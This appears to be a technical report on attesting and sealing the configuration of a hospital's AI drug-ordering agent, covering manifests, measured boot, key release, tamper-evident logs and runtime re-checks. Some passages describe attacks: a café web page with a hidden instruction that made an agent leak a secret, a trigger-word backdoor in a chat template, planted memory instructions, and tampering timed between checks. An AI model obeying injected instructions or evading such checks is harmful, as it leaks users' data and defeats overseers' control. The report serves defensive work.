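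Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a cheaper method. At temperature zero, a model nearly always begins its answer to a given prompt with the same word. For a few prompts, two words are almost tied, so the answer varies from one request to the next. A very small change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the words disappears. Chauvin and colleagues find five such prompts and send each one three times. If the two words are equally likely, three answers to one prompt will agree by chance a quarter of the time, but all five prompts will do so together only about once in a thousand checks:

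0.25⁵ ≈ 0.001

A 23-day study of 53 commercial endpoints found lasting changes in eight. One of these matched an entry in the provider's changelog, where the provider reported that it now sent requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would have cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

At that price, a hospital whose vendor relies on a hosted model has little reason not to run such checks. But they can miss exactly the sort of change the hospital fears. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, prove a limit on every test that uses only outputs. If ε is the average amount by which a change shifts the outputs on the test inputs, then N tests can raise the chance of an alarm by at most:

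N × ε

Suppose the missing line about kidney function alters the draft for one test chart in 10,000. A hundred tests would then raise the chance of an alarm by at most one percentage point. If no test chart describes a patient with poor kidney function, ε is zero, and more tests won't help. Comparing the prompt's hash reveals the change at once. A provider could also prepare for known questions, so Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some private and changing them over time.

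They recommend attestation for regulatory decisions and fingerprinting for research and continuous monitoring. The hospital's question is closer to a regulator's, so the hospital should ask for attestation wherever the provider offers it. Fingerprinting is still a useful addition because it can reveal a fault that changes the agent's answers even when every hash matches.

### The components one by one

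The configuration of the hospital's agent has ten components. The frequencies below are rough expectations and will vary between vendors.

| Component | What to hash | How often it changes | What a missed change could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every weight file, and any adapter (a small set of extra weights from fine-tuning) | Every few months | Alter the drug or dose for any patient |
| Tokenizer and chat template | The rules that split text into pieces, and the template that combines instructions with messages | Usually with the weights | Garble a drug name or slip in hidden instructions |
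| System prompt | The full text after the software has joined its fixed parts | Monthly or more often | Remove a rule, such as the one about kidney function |
| Retrieval index | The reference documents, the searchable index built from them and the search settings | Weekly or daily | Supply an outdated dose limit |
| Tools and permissions | Each tool's code and description, and the list of permitted actions | Every month or two | Let the agent submit an order it should only draft |
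| Safety filters | Their code or weights, thresholds and on/off switches | A few times a year | Let a very high dose through |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, length limit and similar values | Rarely | Make drafts erratic or cut off a warning |
| Serving code | The packaged program with all its libraries | Every week or two | Produce wrong text from the right weights |
| Firmware | The measurements that the TPM or processor takes at start-up | A few times a year | Weaken the protection under everything else |
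| Routing | The rules that choose a server, with separate attestation of each server | Daily or continuously | Send some charts to an unapproved agent |

People often check only the weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year. Hashes of the weights would presumably have matched throughout. A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to load balancing. A configuration error put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers, and a compiler fault sometimes discarded the most likely next word. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting.

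A seal on each server would have helped with the routing error, because the wrong servers had a different configuration. It would have helped less with the other two faults, which came from deliberate deployments. The hashes would have changed, but Anthropic would probably have approved the new ones, since it didn't yet know about the faults.

System prompts are easy to change, but the effects of a change are hard to judge. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to make its coding agent less wordy, then removed it four days later because it had hurt the quality of the code. InfoQ (2026) reports that weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but broader tests afterwards showed a 3% drop in quality. Prompt changes can also bypass approval. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that an unauthorised change to its Grok bot's prompt in May 2025 directed the bot to give a specific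 response on a political topic. xAI responded by publishing its prompts, but outsiders would need attestation to know that the published prompt is the one running.

The sealed configuration should include a hash of each tool's code as well as its name. Nguyen and Husain identify each approved tool by the names of its function and the file module that contains it. A hash would also detect code edits that leave those names unchanged. Permissions need the same protection as code. *KNOX* (2026), a design for running AI models under regulatory limits, derives a permission policy from the user's request, the available system calls and the applicable rules. It then signs the policy together with hashes of all these inputs, so nobody can later substitute a more permissive policy.

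The server doesn't have to hash every component again for each draft, which could be slow because weight files can take up hundreds of gigabytes. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the base model and its adapter once at start-up and uses the result for every later answer. The system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) measures in layers, so adding a component requires measuring only that component.

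### A manifest for the hospital's agent

A manifest lists the components and their approved hashes. To make one, the hospital must first decide how to write each component as bytes. Two settings files that list the temperature and length limit in different orders mean the same thing but have different hashes. Su and colleagues avoid this problem with canonical JSON, a text format with one permitted layout. The hospital could require alphabetical order, no extra spaces, one character encoding and one way of writing numbers. It should also hash each component's name with its contents, so that nobody can swap two entries.

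The hospital puts eight of the ten components into a Merkle tree. It leaves out firmware, which the TPM already measures, and routing, which operates outside the server. It signs the approved firmware measurements alongside the tree. To cover routing, the ordering system accepts drafts only from servers that have passed attestation.

A real tree would use a function such as SHA-256, whose results are too long to work out by hand. The example below gives each component an invented three-digit hash and joins two hashes, a and b, with a toy function:

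J(a, b) = the last three digits of 7a + 3b

| Left | Right | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| Weights: 412 | Tokenizer and template: 587 | 645 |
| System prompt: 230 | Drug reference index: 941 | 433 |
| Tools and permissions: 365 | Dose filter: 708 | 679 |
| Sampling settings: 154 | Serving code: 619 | 935 |
| 645 | 433 | 814 |
| 679 | 935 | 558 |
| 814 | 558 | **372** |

The last number, 372, is the root, and the hospital's certifiers sign it. Suppose an engineer changes one character in the prompt, and the prompt's hash becomes 876. Joining this with the index gives 955 instead of 433. The next join gives 380 instead of 814, and the root becomes 334. The signature was for 372, so the check fails. The hospital can then compare the eight component hashes with the approved ones and see that only the prompt has changed.

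The tree also lets the vendor prove one component without disclosing the others. Suppose an inspector has a copy of the approved dose filter and wants to confirm that the signed configuration includes it. The inspector hashes the filter and gets 708. The vendor supplies three more hashes: 365 for the tools, 935 for the sampling settings and serving code together, and 814 for the other four components. The inspector then calculates:

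J(365, 708) = 679
J(679, 935) = 558
J(814, 558) = 372

The result matches the signed root, and the inspector has not seen the weights or the prompt. With eight components, a proof for one of them needs three sibling hashes because 2³ = 8. Anyone could easily forge a proof with the toy function, so a real tree needs a hash function as collision-resistant as SHA-256.

Bicakci uses a chain instead, like the one in a TPM register. A chain detects changes equally well, but proving that one of eight components is included requires up to seven other hashes. Bicakci also puts the signed manifest in a public log, so the agency can't later change its account of what it approved.

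A hash keeps a private value secret only if nobody can guess the value, although *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* states that hashes of private values reveal nothing about them. There may be only a few thousand plausible combinations of sampling settings, so a competitor could hash them all and look for a match. The vendor can prevent this by adding a long random string to each component before hashing it and showing the string only to people entitled to check that component.

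### Signed models and bills of materials

A manifest records which files may run, but not where they came from. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that model producers attach signed claims to each model. Some claims describe training, including the versions of the data and code. Others describe the release, including the file format, any embedded code and security scan results. The producer writes the training claims in a format called in-toto and signs them through Sigstore, a signing system for software. Each claim includes the model's hash, so nobody can reuse the claim for a different file with the same name.

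Tan and colleagues record the release claims in an AI bill of materials, an inventory of what a model contains and depends on, using version 1.6 of the CycloneDX format. A gate checks the claims before anyone loads the model, then admits, quarantines or blocks it. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code while loading. The gate quarantines it until someone converts it to a safe format or supplies the missing evidence. Tan and colleagues have not yet tested the gate, and they accept that signatures and scans can't rule out a hidden backdoor in the weights.

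The hospital still needs its own certifiers to sign the manifest, because the producer's signature shows that the weights came from the producer but not that the pharmacists tested them.

### Broad and narrow seals

A narrow seal covers a few components and rarely interrupts anyone, but it can miss changes that affect the system's output. Su and colleagues used a manifest that covered six parts of an AI system but left out the temperature and the chat template. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed a third of the outputs, and inserting an instruction through the chat template changed 77.5%, yet the manifest check passed every time. They also hid an instruction in the template that took effect only when a trigger word appeared. The system's decisions on ordinary tests did not change, but 86.2% of its answers to triggered inputs were harmful.

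Su and colleagues then made two harmless changes to parts the manifest did cover, rewording the prompt and installing a minor software update. Neither change affected any decision, but the manifest check failed every time. They regard this as correct behaviour, since the check detects changes and a person decides whether they matter. Their manifest only reports a mismatch, though, while the hospital's seal would stop the agent from starting.

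Some invented figures show how often that might happen. Suppose that in a year the vendor releases new weights twice, each time with a new tokenizer, and changes the prompt 12 times, the tools 6 times, the dose filter 4 times and the sampling settings twice. It also updates the serving code 24 times and the drug reference every week:

2 + 12 + 6 + 4 + 2 + 24 + 52 = 102

If each change arrives separately, someone has to approve a new root about twice a week. Pharmacists who had to repeat their full evaluation each time would soon fall behind or start approving changes without checking them. The hospital might also delay security updates to avoid the work.

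The hospital can seal everything that could alter a draft and vary the amount of review. This is better than narrowing the seal, because it is hard to know in advance which changes are harmless. Anthropic's load-balancing change was routine too. In this example, the serving code and the drug reference account for 76 of the 102 changes. Automatically comparing drafts on a fixed set of charts might be enough for most of those, with the pharmacists reviewing the other 26. The certifiers should still sign every new root, so that an engineer can't pass off a major change as a minor one.

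### What nobody can fix in advance

Some of what influences the agent, such as each patient's chart, doesn't exist when the certifiers sign the manifest. The hospital can seal the program that reads the charts and record a hash of each chart as the agent uses it. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* commits to each private input before the model runs, then signs a record connecting that input with the model, the prompt and the output. An investigator with access to the chart could later confirm that it was the one the agent used. To reproduce a draft, the hospital would also need the random-number generator's recorded state. According to Sokolov, the starting seed can replace that state only if the generator restarts each time under a fixed algorithm.

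Agent memory is riskier, because an agent may treat notes from an earlier session much like instructions. OpenAI found that memory made GPT-4o's flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory generally did so. The simplest solution is to give the hospital's agent no memory between patients, since it doesn't need any to draft orders. An agent that needs memory could start each day from an approved copy of its memory, and the hospital could log everything the agent adds.

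Live web pages can change between requests. Where possible, the hospital should copy the pages into the drug reference, so that the pharmacists approve the copy and the seal covers it. If the agent must read live pages, the manifest can list the permitted addresses, and the server can record a hash of each page it receives.

A page can also contain instructions meant to hijack the agent. In a demonstration by Shiina and colleagues, a user told an agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address, and the agent obeyed without telling the user. Their system records the contents, recipient and stated reason of every outgoing request before sending it, in a log that the provider cannot alter undetected. This added only 0.44% to the agent's running time on a standard set of tasks. The log exposed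 the leak afterwards but did not prevent it, so the hospital would still need to limit which addresses the agent can contact.

Tools that run on other companies' servers leave the largest gap. The hospital can seal a tool's address, its description, the agent's permission to use it and the local code that calls it, but it can't hash the program running on the other company's server. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, suggest fixing the full set of tools before a session and including it in the hardware's measurement. A relying party could then confirm that the agent has those tools and no others. They present the idea as speculative, and note that it would not show that the tools suit the task or are free of flaws. Tools that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together, as when an agent that can both read charts and send email leaks patient records.

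The hospital can ask the operator of a remote tool to attest its own server. If the operator refuses, the manifest should mark the tool as unsealed. The agent could still use an unsealed drug-interaction service for lookups, as long as the service can't change an order and the sealed dose filter checks the draft afterwards.

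## Sealing the configuration and releasing the keys

The hospital has a manifest for its agent, and the pharmacists and the auditor have signed the manifest's root, 372. But an engineer could still start the server with the shortened prompt, because the signatures don't prevent it. To seal the configuration, the hospital has to withhold something the agent can't work without, usually the key that decrypts the model's weights, until an outside party has checked the machine.

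Suppose the agent now runs in the outside data centre in a confidential virtual machine (CVM), a TEE that protects a whole virtual machine. The auditor runs the verifier and a key broker, a service that holds keys and releases them under a written policy.

### Approving and signing the reference values

Days before the server starts, the vendor encrypts the weights and builds the virtual machine's image, which contains the operating system, the serving code, a start-up program and the manifest's root. The pharmacists test the agent in that form. They and the auditor then sign the image's hash, and the auditor gives it to the verifier as a reference value.

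The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) advises people who receive a model with signed claims to first decide whether they trust the signer. The verifier also needs that decision in advance. Otherwise an intruder could create a new key pair and sign a manifest that approves the shortened prompt, and the signature would be valid.

Under the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), OPAQUE's standard for releasing encrypted weights to customers' machines, the broker pins the approved manifest by storing its identity beforehand, so the server asking for the key cannot supply its own policy.

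Old approvals are also a risk, because last year's prompt once had valid signatures. IETF's *CoRIM* (2026), a draft format for telling verifiers what state to expect, includes a list of the currently active sources of reference values. The auditor can use such a list to retire old values when new ones replace them.

### Measuring each stage of the boot

When the server starts, each stage measures the next one before running it and adds the result to a register. The rule is the one from measured boot:

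new = hash(old ‖ measurement)

The toy function from the manifest example can replace the hash here. The register's new value is then the last three digits of 7 × old + 3 × measurement. The register starts at 0, and the measurements are invented.

| Stage | What measures it | Measurement | Calculation | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | Firmware | 214 | 7 × 0 + 3 × 214 = 642 | 642 |
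| Kernel | Bootloader | 583 | 7 × 642 + 3 × 583 = 6,243 | 243 |
| Start-up program and manifest root | Kernel | 741 | 7 × 243 + 3 × 741 = 3,924 | **924** |

The approved value is 924. Swapping the last two measurements changes it to 768, whereas simply adding the measurements would give 1,538 in any order. The order matters because each stage measures the next, and a verifier couldn't determine from an unordered list of the three loaded components which of them had measured the others.

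Suppose an intruder replaces the kernel with one whose measurement is 590. The bootloader records this before the kernel runs, which brings the register to 264. The kernel then controls the machine, so it can start the agent without a dose filter and still report the approved measurement, 741, for the last stage. But the register ends at 071, because 7 × 264 + 3 × 741 = 4,071. A corrupt stage can falsify every later measurement but not its own, which was recorded before it ran.

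To get back to 924, the kernel would have to report a false measurement. Finding one is easy with the toy function, because trying all 1,000 possibilities turns up 692, since 7 × 264 + 3 × 692 = 3,924. A real hash function's pre-image resistance prevents the kernel from finding such a measurement.

In a CVM, the processor itself hashes the initial image, so this part of the record does not depend on the data-centre company's software. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, changing the bootloader, kernel, drivers, inference server or any policy-relevant setting alters the measurements. Somebody must approve the new measurements before the production keys become available again.

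The weights are often too large to put in the image. Shiina and colleagues, whose system logs every outgoing request, instead include the expected model version and a hash of each model file. At start-up, a loader compares the downloaded weights, tokenizer and configuration with those hashes, and the inference server may load the model only if they match. The processor measures only the fairly small image, but the hashes in it fix the contents of more than 60 gigabytes of weights. Removing the loader's check would change the image's measurement.

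The hospital can do the same with its manifest. The start-up program hashes the components, works out the root and stops if it isn't 372. Because that number is inside the measured image, changing it would also change the register's final value.

### Recording a bad state or refusing to start

Attestation "discloses rather than defeats" attacks, as Thomas and colleagues put it. A register at 071 accurately records a corrupt kernel, but it does not stop the agent from drafting orders.

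IMA, the part of Linux that checks program files, can add a file's hash to a TPM register and let the program run, or it can raise an error when the hash differs from the required one. Thomas and colleagues use the second mode for their sensitive programs. This refusal is fast and needs no network, but it happens inside the kernel, so an intruder who corrupts the kernel can remove it.

A TPM can enforce a stronger refusal by encrypting a key so that it works only when loaded back into the TPM while the registers hold chosen values. If the vendor ties the weights' key to 924, a server whose registers hold 071 cannot decrypt the weights. However, no outside party takes part in this decision. Whoever prepares the encrypted key chooses which value counts as approved, and the auditor can't easily withdraw that approval if someone later discovers a dangerous fault.

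A remote key broker moves the decision to launch outside the system's perimeter. The server has only encrypted weights on its disk, and the broker has the key. If the check fails, the server can't decrypt the weights, so the model can't launch even if nobody reads the alarm. The documentation for NVIDIA's FLARE, software for training models across several organisations, describes the same method for whole disk partitions. The broker withholds their keys until the machine passes remote attestation.

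Withholding the key from an altered server protects the vendor more than the hospital. The server can't run the approved weights without the key, but someone could load a different, unencrypted model and connect it to the wards. The hospital should therefore also withhold the credential that the agent needs to read charts and submit drafts, so that a substitute agent can't do either. Shiina and colleagues protect users' saved conversations in a similar way, encrypting them under a key that they release only to servers with the approved measurement.

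### The challenge and the evidence

Once the CVM has started, it asks the broker for a challenge. The broker replies with a new nonce and adds it to a list of nonces awaiting an answer. It removes each one after a single use or after a few minutes, whichever comes first. The server also creates a new pair of transport keys and keeps the private one in protected memory. The processor then signs evidence that, in simplified form, looks like this:

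evidence = Sign_CPU(M ‖ nonce ‖ public transport key)

M is the measurement of the running system. The graphics chip (GPU), which does most of the model's calculations, needs to supply evidence too. According to ACM Queue, Nvidia's H100 checks and measures its own boot sequence, opens a secure session with its driver inside the processor's TEE, and produces a signed set of measurements.

The broker should require attestation reports from both the GPU and the processor's TEE, each tied to the same challenge. Intel explains that a GPU's protected area relies on the processor's TEE to establish trust in the GPU and to manage the data passing between them. If the broker checked only the GPU, a genuine H100 in a compromised server could pass while a corrupt driver changed the prompts on their way to it.

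### Checking the evidence and releasing the key

The verifier checks the signatures, the nonce and the measurements, as in Bicakci's grant-scoring design. It also checks that nobody has used the nonce before, that the firmware versions and security settings are approved, and that the manufacturer has not revoked any of the certificates. A stolen key passes until the manufacturer revokes its certificate.

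The verifier should check the settings as carefully as the hashes, because a CVM started in a debugging mode could have the right hash for every file while the host reads its memory. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the verifier rejects evidence that is stale or that shows a disabled security feature, unexpected firmware or an unapproved GPU state.

If everything matches, the broker encrypts the key to the weights with the public transport key in the evidence. This stops a relay attack, in which a compromised server asks for a challenge, forwards it to a sound server, and returns the sound server's evidence as its own. The broker accepts the evidence, but only the sound server can decrypt the key it sends back. If the evidence didn't include the transport key, the compromised server could attach its own transport key and gain access to the weights.

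The sound server decrypts the weights inside protected memory and begins to accept charts. From then on, the serving code can use the decrypted weights and may hold the key. The Agentic AI Foundation article *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by Imran Siddique of OPAQUE, warns that an approved application that can export the weights can still do so after attestation. Whoever signs the image has to check for export functions before signing.

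### A log that the operator cannot rewrite

The broker should record every decision, including refusals. If it logged only approvals, an insider could try dozens of altered images without leaving a trace. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* calls for entries that identify the request, the key and the policy version. These entries don't need to contain patient data.

If the data-centre company or the vendor stores these entries in an ordinary database, it can edit them later. A transparency log makes such edits detectable. It keeps an append-only history, usually in a Merkle tree, and its operator signs the root. Suppose the auditor saves the root when the log has four entries, R₄. After four more entries, the new root is:

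R₈ = H(R₄ ‖ S)

Here S is a hash that covers entries 5 to 8. The auditor asks for S, joins it to the saved R₄, and checks that the result equals the new root. If the operator has altered entry 2, the first half of the tree no longer hashes to R₄, and the check fails. Even for a long log, the auditor needs only a short list of hashes.

Shiina and colleagues describe two tricks that this check can miss. In a split view, the operator keeps two histories and shows one to the hospital and the other to the auditor. In a rollback, the operator presents Monday's log on Wednesday, without the latest entries. Each history is consistent by itself, so readers have to compare the roots they received or rely on independent witnesses to do so. The hospital, the vendor and the auditor could exchange their latest roots once a week.

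Another solution is to run the log inside a TEE, where protected code keeps track of the latest entry. In Shiina and colleagues' system, when a user asks for the records, the log signs the number of the last entry, n, together with a nonce from the user. The user then checks that entries 1 to n are all there. This would detect the deletion of entries from the end, which Nguyen and Husain's hash-linked log could not do.

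A TEE alone doesn't prevent a split view, because an operator could run two copies of the log and both would pass attestation. Shiina and colleagues therefore identify each log by its public key and fix that key in the inference server's configuration, where users can check it. Their log runs on three machines. If crashes destroy too much of its protected state, the log loses its signing key, and users can no longer retrieve and verify the old records from it.

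The broker should write the log entry before it releases the key. Shiina and colleagues apply this rule to outgoing data. When they deliberately made the log fail, the requests that depended on it did not go out. Confirmation took an average of 43 milliseconds in their agent tests, a delay that a hospital would not notice when starting a server.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE's standard follows much the same sequence up to the release of the key. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements of the serving software and the evidence the hardware must supply. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key-release service, both sign it. According to Help Net Security, the workload requests a single-use challenge, the attestation ties that challenge to the workload's measurement and a transport key, and the broker checks the evidence before encrypting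 the decryption key for that workload.

Siddique's article tests this with two requests under one manifest. The first reports the approved measurement and receives a key. The second reports a changed measurement, and the broker refuses it with the reason `measurement not in accepted_measurements`. The test used no real hardware. The software simulated the attestation evidence, and the key was a placeholder.

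The public test suite has the same limitation. Its 91 checks, in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10, all pass. They cover the manifest's signatures, key release, custody while the model runs, and derived models. But the suite uses synthetic certificates and skips the cryptographic check of GPU evidence. In the public quick-start example, the broker and the workload run in the same Python process. This is fine for testing logic, but code that could corrupt either one could also corrupt the other.

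OPAQUE also reports running the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers, hosted by Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. So there is public evidence that the release rules work as written, but the hardware evidence comes from the company that designed the standard. A hospital would need to repeat the hardware test on the machine it plans to use. The specification has not reached version 1.0, and Siddique himself calls the suite a self-test, not independent certification.

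OPAQUE designed WCM to protect the model from the customer, but the two signatures could also help the hospital. If the auditor acted as custodian, the vendor could not on its own add a measurement to the approved list, and the auditor could refuse to sign for any image that lacked the dose filter.

### NVIDIA's reference architecture

Nvidia has published a design for running a company's private model on somebody else's servers. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* names five parts: a measured CVM image, a processor and GPU in confidential mode, an attestation verifier, a service that manages keys, and logging. Together they must meet seven requirements:

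1. Start the workload inside a measured CVM.
2. Produce fresh evidence for the processor, GPU, image, launch settings and firmware.
3. Release the model's key only after the evidence matches the policy and includes the verifier's nonce.
4. Keep keys out of any storage the host can see, and away from the usual tools for managing virtual machines.
5. Keep the model's files encrypted whenever they are outside the CVM.
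6. Fail closed if the evidence, reference values, policy or supporting certificates don't match.
7. Record attestation and key release without recording prompts, responses, weights, keys or customer data.

Other companies' products can satisfy the design if they provide equivalent evidence and enforce an equivalent policy. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes one version, built with the security company Fortanix, that NVIDIA validated on servers with AMD's SEV-SNP and its own RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs.

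The design also separates the people who run the server from those who approve it. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a key-release authority controls the reference values, the verifier's policy and the release of keys, but by default has no administrative access to the servers. The platform operator runs the servers but can't obtain the keys. The operator can still switch a machine off or refuse to start it, since the design doesn't try to guarantee availability.

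This is close to the separation the hospital wants, but the document lists two threats the design does not protect against: a malicious image from the model provider and a compromised key-release administrator. The model provider is the hospital's vendor, the party under examination, and in Nvidia's flow it also writes the release policy. So the auditor should inspect the image before approving its hash, and the release policy should also require the pharmacists' signature. No administrator should be able to approve an image alone, though the hospital still has to rely on the broker's staff to enforce that rule.

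### Five faults in the launch

Faults that let the launch succeed are more dangerous than those that stop it with an error message, so the hospital needs to test that keys are withheld when they should be before the agent drafts its first real order. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* suggests doing this with a harmless sample key. An approved machine should receive the key, while one with altered launch settings, expired certificates or a GPU outside confidential mode should not.

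| Fault | How it shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Stale challenge | Yesterday's report still obtains a key, or one nonce appears twice in the log | Have the verifier create each nonce, accept it once and set a time limit. After a slow start, issue a new one |
| Wrong reference value | An unaltered server fails every time, or a retired prompt passes | Log which reference value the verifier used. Correct it from the approved build and retire old values |
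| Unmeasured accelerator | The verdict contains no GPU result, or the key arrives while confidential mode is off | Require processor and GPU evidence for the same challenge, and refuse if either is missing |
| Verifier run by the operator | No error appears, but one of the operator's staff can get a harmless test change approved alone | Move the verifier, reference values and keys to the auditor, then repeat the two-list test |
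| Launch proceeds when the check is unavailable | The agent starts with the verifier disconnected, or the log has no key release for that start | Fail closed, delete any stored copy of the key and arrange a backup |

A mismatch can have causes other than tampering. NVIDIA (2026) notes that checking one device's measurements against another device's reference file will always fail. Google Cloud lists a known issue, which it says it and NVIDIA are working to fix, in which GPU attestation may report a mismatched record. If the list of approved values needs a new entry, it should come from the vendor's signed build, after someone has found the cause of the mismatch. Staff who often see such errors may be tempted to copy the reported measurement into the list instead, but that would approve whatever happens to be running.

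Missing reference values are harder to notice. Under Nvidia's instructions, the verifier ignores any measurement that has no reference value, so a component that nobody listed passes without a warning. The auditor can guard against this by keeping a list of the measurements that must have a reference value and refusing the launch if any of those values is missing.

Shiina and colleagues check the GPU with a program that runs inside the CVM on the operator's own server. The program confirms the GPU's evidence and mode before the inference server may start, and users rely on its result. Even though it runs on the operator's server, the operator can't change it without users seeing a different measurement, because the program is part of the measured image.

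Letting a launch proceed without a check is a fail-open policy, with the weakness already described for Al Shehri's gate. It usually starts as a reasonable precaution against losing the agent on a ward to a network fault, but failing closed causes little disruption. If the verifier is unavailable 0.1% of the time, failing closed blocks about one start in 1,000, and the doctors write those orders themselves.

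The hospital can make outages rarer without weakening the check. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* allows a local cache of the GPU certificates and related data that the verifier needs, so the launch doesn't have to depend on reaching NVIDIA that morning. A second verifier in another organisation would also reduce outages. If each verifier is down 0.1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both are down for only about one in a million starts. But if either one can approve a release, an intruder needs to forge only one of two signatures. If each signature has a 1% chance of being forged in a given year, the yearly risk rises from 1% to about 2%, so a cache and a spare machine under the same auditor are the better first purchase.

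## Keeping the seal true after the system starts

The auditor's broker checks the hospital's server at 8 a.m., finds the approved measurements and releases the keys. When the agent drafts an order an hour later, those measurements show what the server loaded, but it may now be running something else. This time between measuring a system and relying on it is the check-to-use gap.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) names "checked once, trusted forever" as a recurring cause of security failures in such agents, as when software checks an add-on package's signature at installation and never again. The simulation by Nguyen and Husain has a similar limit. It checks an agent when a request first enters the network, but not the agents in other offices or organisations that the request reaches later.

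### How a running system departs from its seal

A crafted input can exploit a flaw in a program and change what it does in memory, even though the program's file still has the approved hash. In the email gateway that Thomas and colleagues studied, one malicious message could make a long-running process mishandle every message after it. A rootkit does the same kind of damage to the kernel.

Authorised updates are probably much more common. In the earlier example, the agent's components changed 102 times a year. If an engineer installs one of those changes on a running server, that morning's measurement no longer matches what the server is running.

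An agent with memory also changes through use. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that hostile content in an agent's memory can redirect the agent long after it read the content. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), three models stored a planted instruction and leaked nothing when later asked only for a draft, but leaked data when asked to send it. Monitoring only outcomes would have missed the stored instruction until the data leaked.

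Remote tools can change without anyone touching the hospital's server. Many agents call such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which has a public registry of tool servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the registry. Between versions, 51.1% changed the description, software packages or address they advertise, and 370 servers moved to a different host under the same name. The protocol doesn't notify installed agents of such a move. Pinning a tool to one version number isn't enough to keep its behavior from changing. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 real tools repeatedly over eleven weeks, and seven began to respond differently under an unchanged version number.

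An agent with permission to edit its own settings can break the seal even if no intruder is involved. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes agents that keep their memory and configuration in ordinary files with no integrity check. They reload the configuration at every start, so one bad edit affects all later conversations.

### How long tampering goes unseen

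Suppose the verifier measures the hospital's server every 15 minutes and the agent takes 200 actions an hour. If tampering begins at a random moment and lasts, it goes unseen for half an interval on average:

15 / 2 = 7.5 minutes
200 × 7.5 / 60 = 25 actions

In the worst case, an intruder tampers with the system just after a check, and the agent takes 50 actions before the next check. If a check fails, the hospital won't know when the tampering began, so the pharmacists should review every draft since the last successful check.

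The delay in responding counts too. With a actions an hour, a check every T hours and a response time of r hours, the average exposure is:

a × (T / 2 + r)

If the alarm goes to an inbox that somebody reads an hour later, exposure rises from 25 actions to 225. The hospital would gain far more by having the ordering system refuse drafts as soon as a check fails than by checking more often.

Brief tampering is harder to catch. If someone switches off the dose filter for three minutes at a random time and then restores it, checks every 15 minutes have a 20% chance of catching it, and about ten drafts go out without the filter. An intruder who knows the schedule could always do this between checks. If the verifier instead checks at completely random times, still four times an hour on average, the intruder can't plan around the checks. But lasting tampering then goes undetected for 15 minutes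 on average, twice as long as before, because some gaps between checks are much longer than others.

### Measuring a running server

Thomas and colleagues built their email gateway on an ordinary four-core Linux desktop and repeated its attestation while it ran. The gateway processed 84,060 requests in ten minutes without attestation and 82,956, or 1.3% fewer, with a check every 15 seconds. A check every minute reduced the number of requests by about 0.9%. At the 15-second interval, compiling the Linux kernel took 2.3% longer, and a web server handled about 2% fewer requests.

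They also attacked the system at several levels:

- They changed each component of the start-up sequence in turn. The TPM registers then held different values, so the system could not obtain the key that signs its evidence.
- They loaded a ready-made malicious module into the running kernel. The next measurement by LKIM, the program that inspects the kernel, exposed it.
- While the kernel was corrupted, they replaced the security policy that separates the gateway's programs. A separate measurement revealed the change.
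- They swapped each of the gateway's programs for a malicious version. Attestation detected every swap that they left in place, and the kernel's file check could also stop the altered programs from starting.

The kernel module matters most for the check-to-use gap, because a measurement taken only at start-up would have missed it. But Thomas and colleagues tested one such module as a representative example, so the result doesn't give a detection rate for rootkits in general. The design also misses changes to a program that an attacker reverses before the next measurement, and it can't handle a rootkit written to deceive LKIM.

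Each attestation took 5.48 seconds on average, 5.05 of them in LKIM, so checks would overlap if the interval were much shorter than six seconds. The experiment did not include an AI model, and it used an emulated TPM; a real chip may sign more slowly. A hospital could inspect the kernel, the prompt and the filter every minute, which would cut the average exposure to fewer than two actions, but it could not rehash the weights that often.

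Most applications have no equivalent of LKIM. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) proposes one for Arm processors that keeps its measuring code and records in memory the application can't alter, even after an attacker takes over the application.

### Other ways to narrow the gap

Repeated measurement finds a change after it has happened. Other remedies prevent some changes or limit how long an old approval remains useful.

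| Remedy | What it limits | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated measurement | Lasting changes to the kernel, programs and settings | About 1.3% of throughput in the gateway test | Tampering starts and ends between checks |
| Short-lived processes | Damage from one malicious input | Start-up time for each patient, and some redesign | The kernel and the model server keep running |
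| Read-only configuration | Edits by the agent or an ordinary intruder | A restart for each approved change | A corrupted kernel lifts the restriction |
| Expiring credentials | The life of an outdated approval or a stolen key | The agent stops if the verifier is down for too long | Misuse before the credential expires |
| Revocation | Approvals that somebody knows are bad | The ordering system must receive notices promptly | Nobody has noticed the problem |
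| Re-sealing | Authorised updates | Review, new signatures and usually a restart | The old version still passes until someone retires it |

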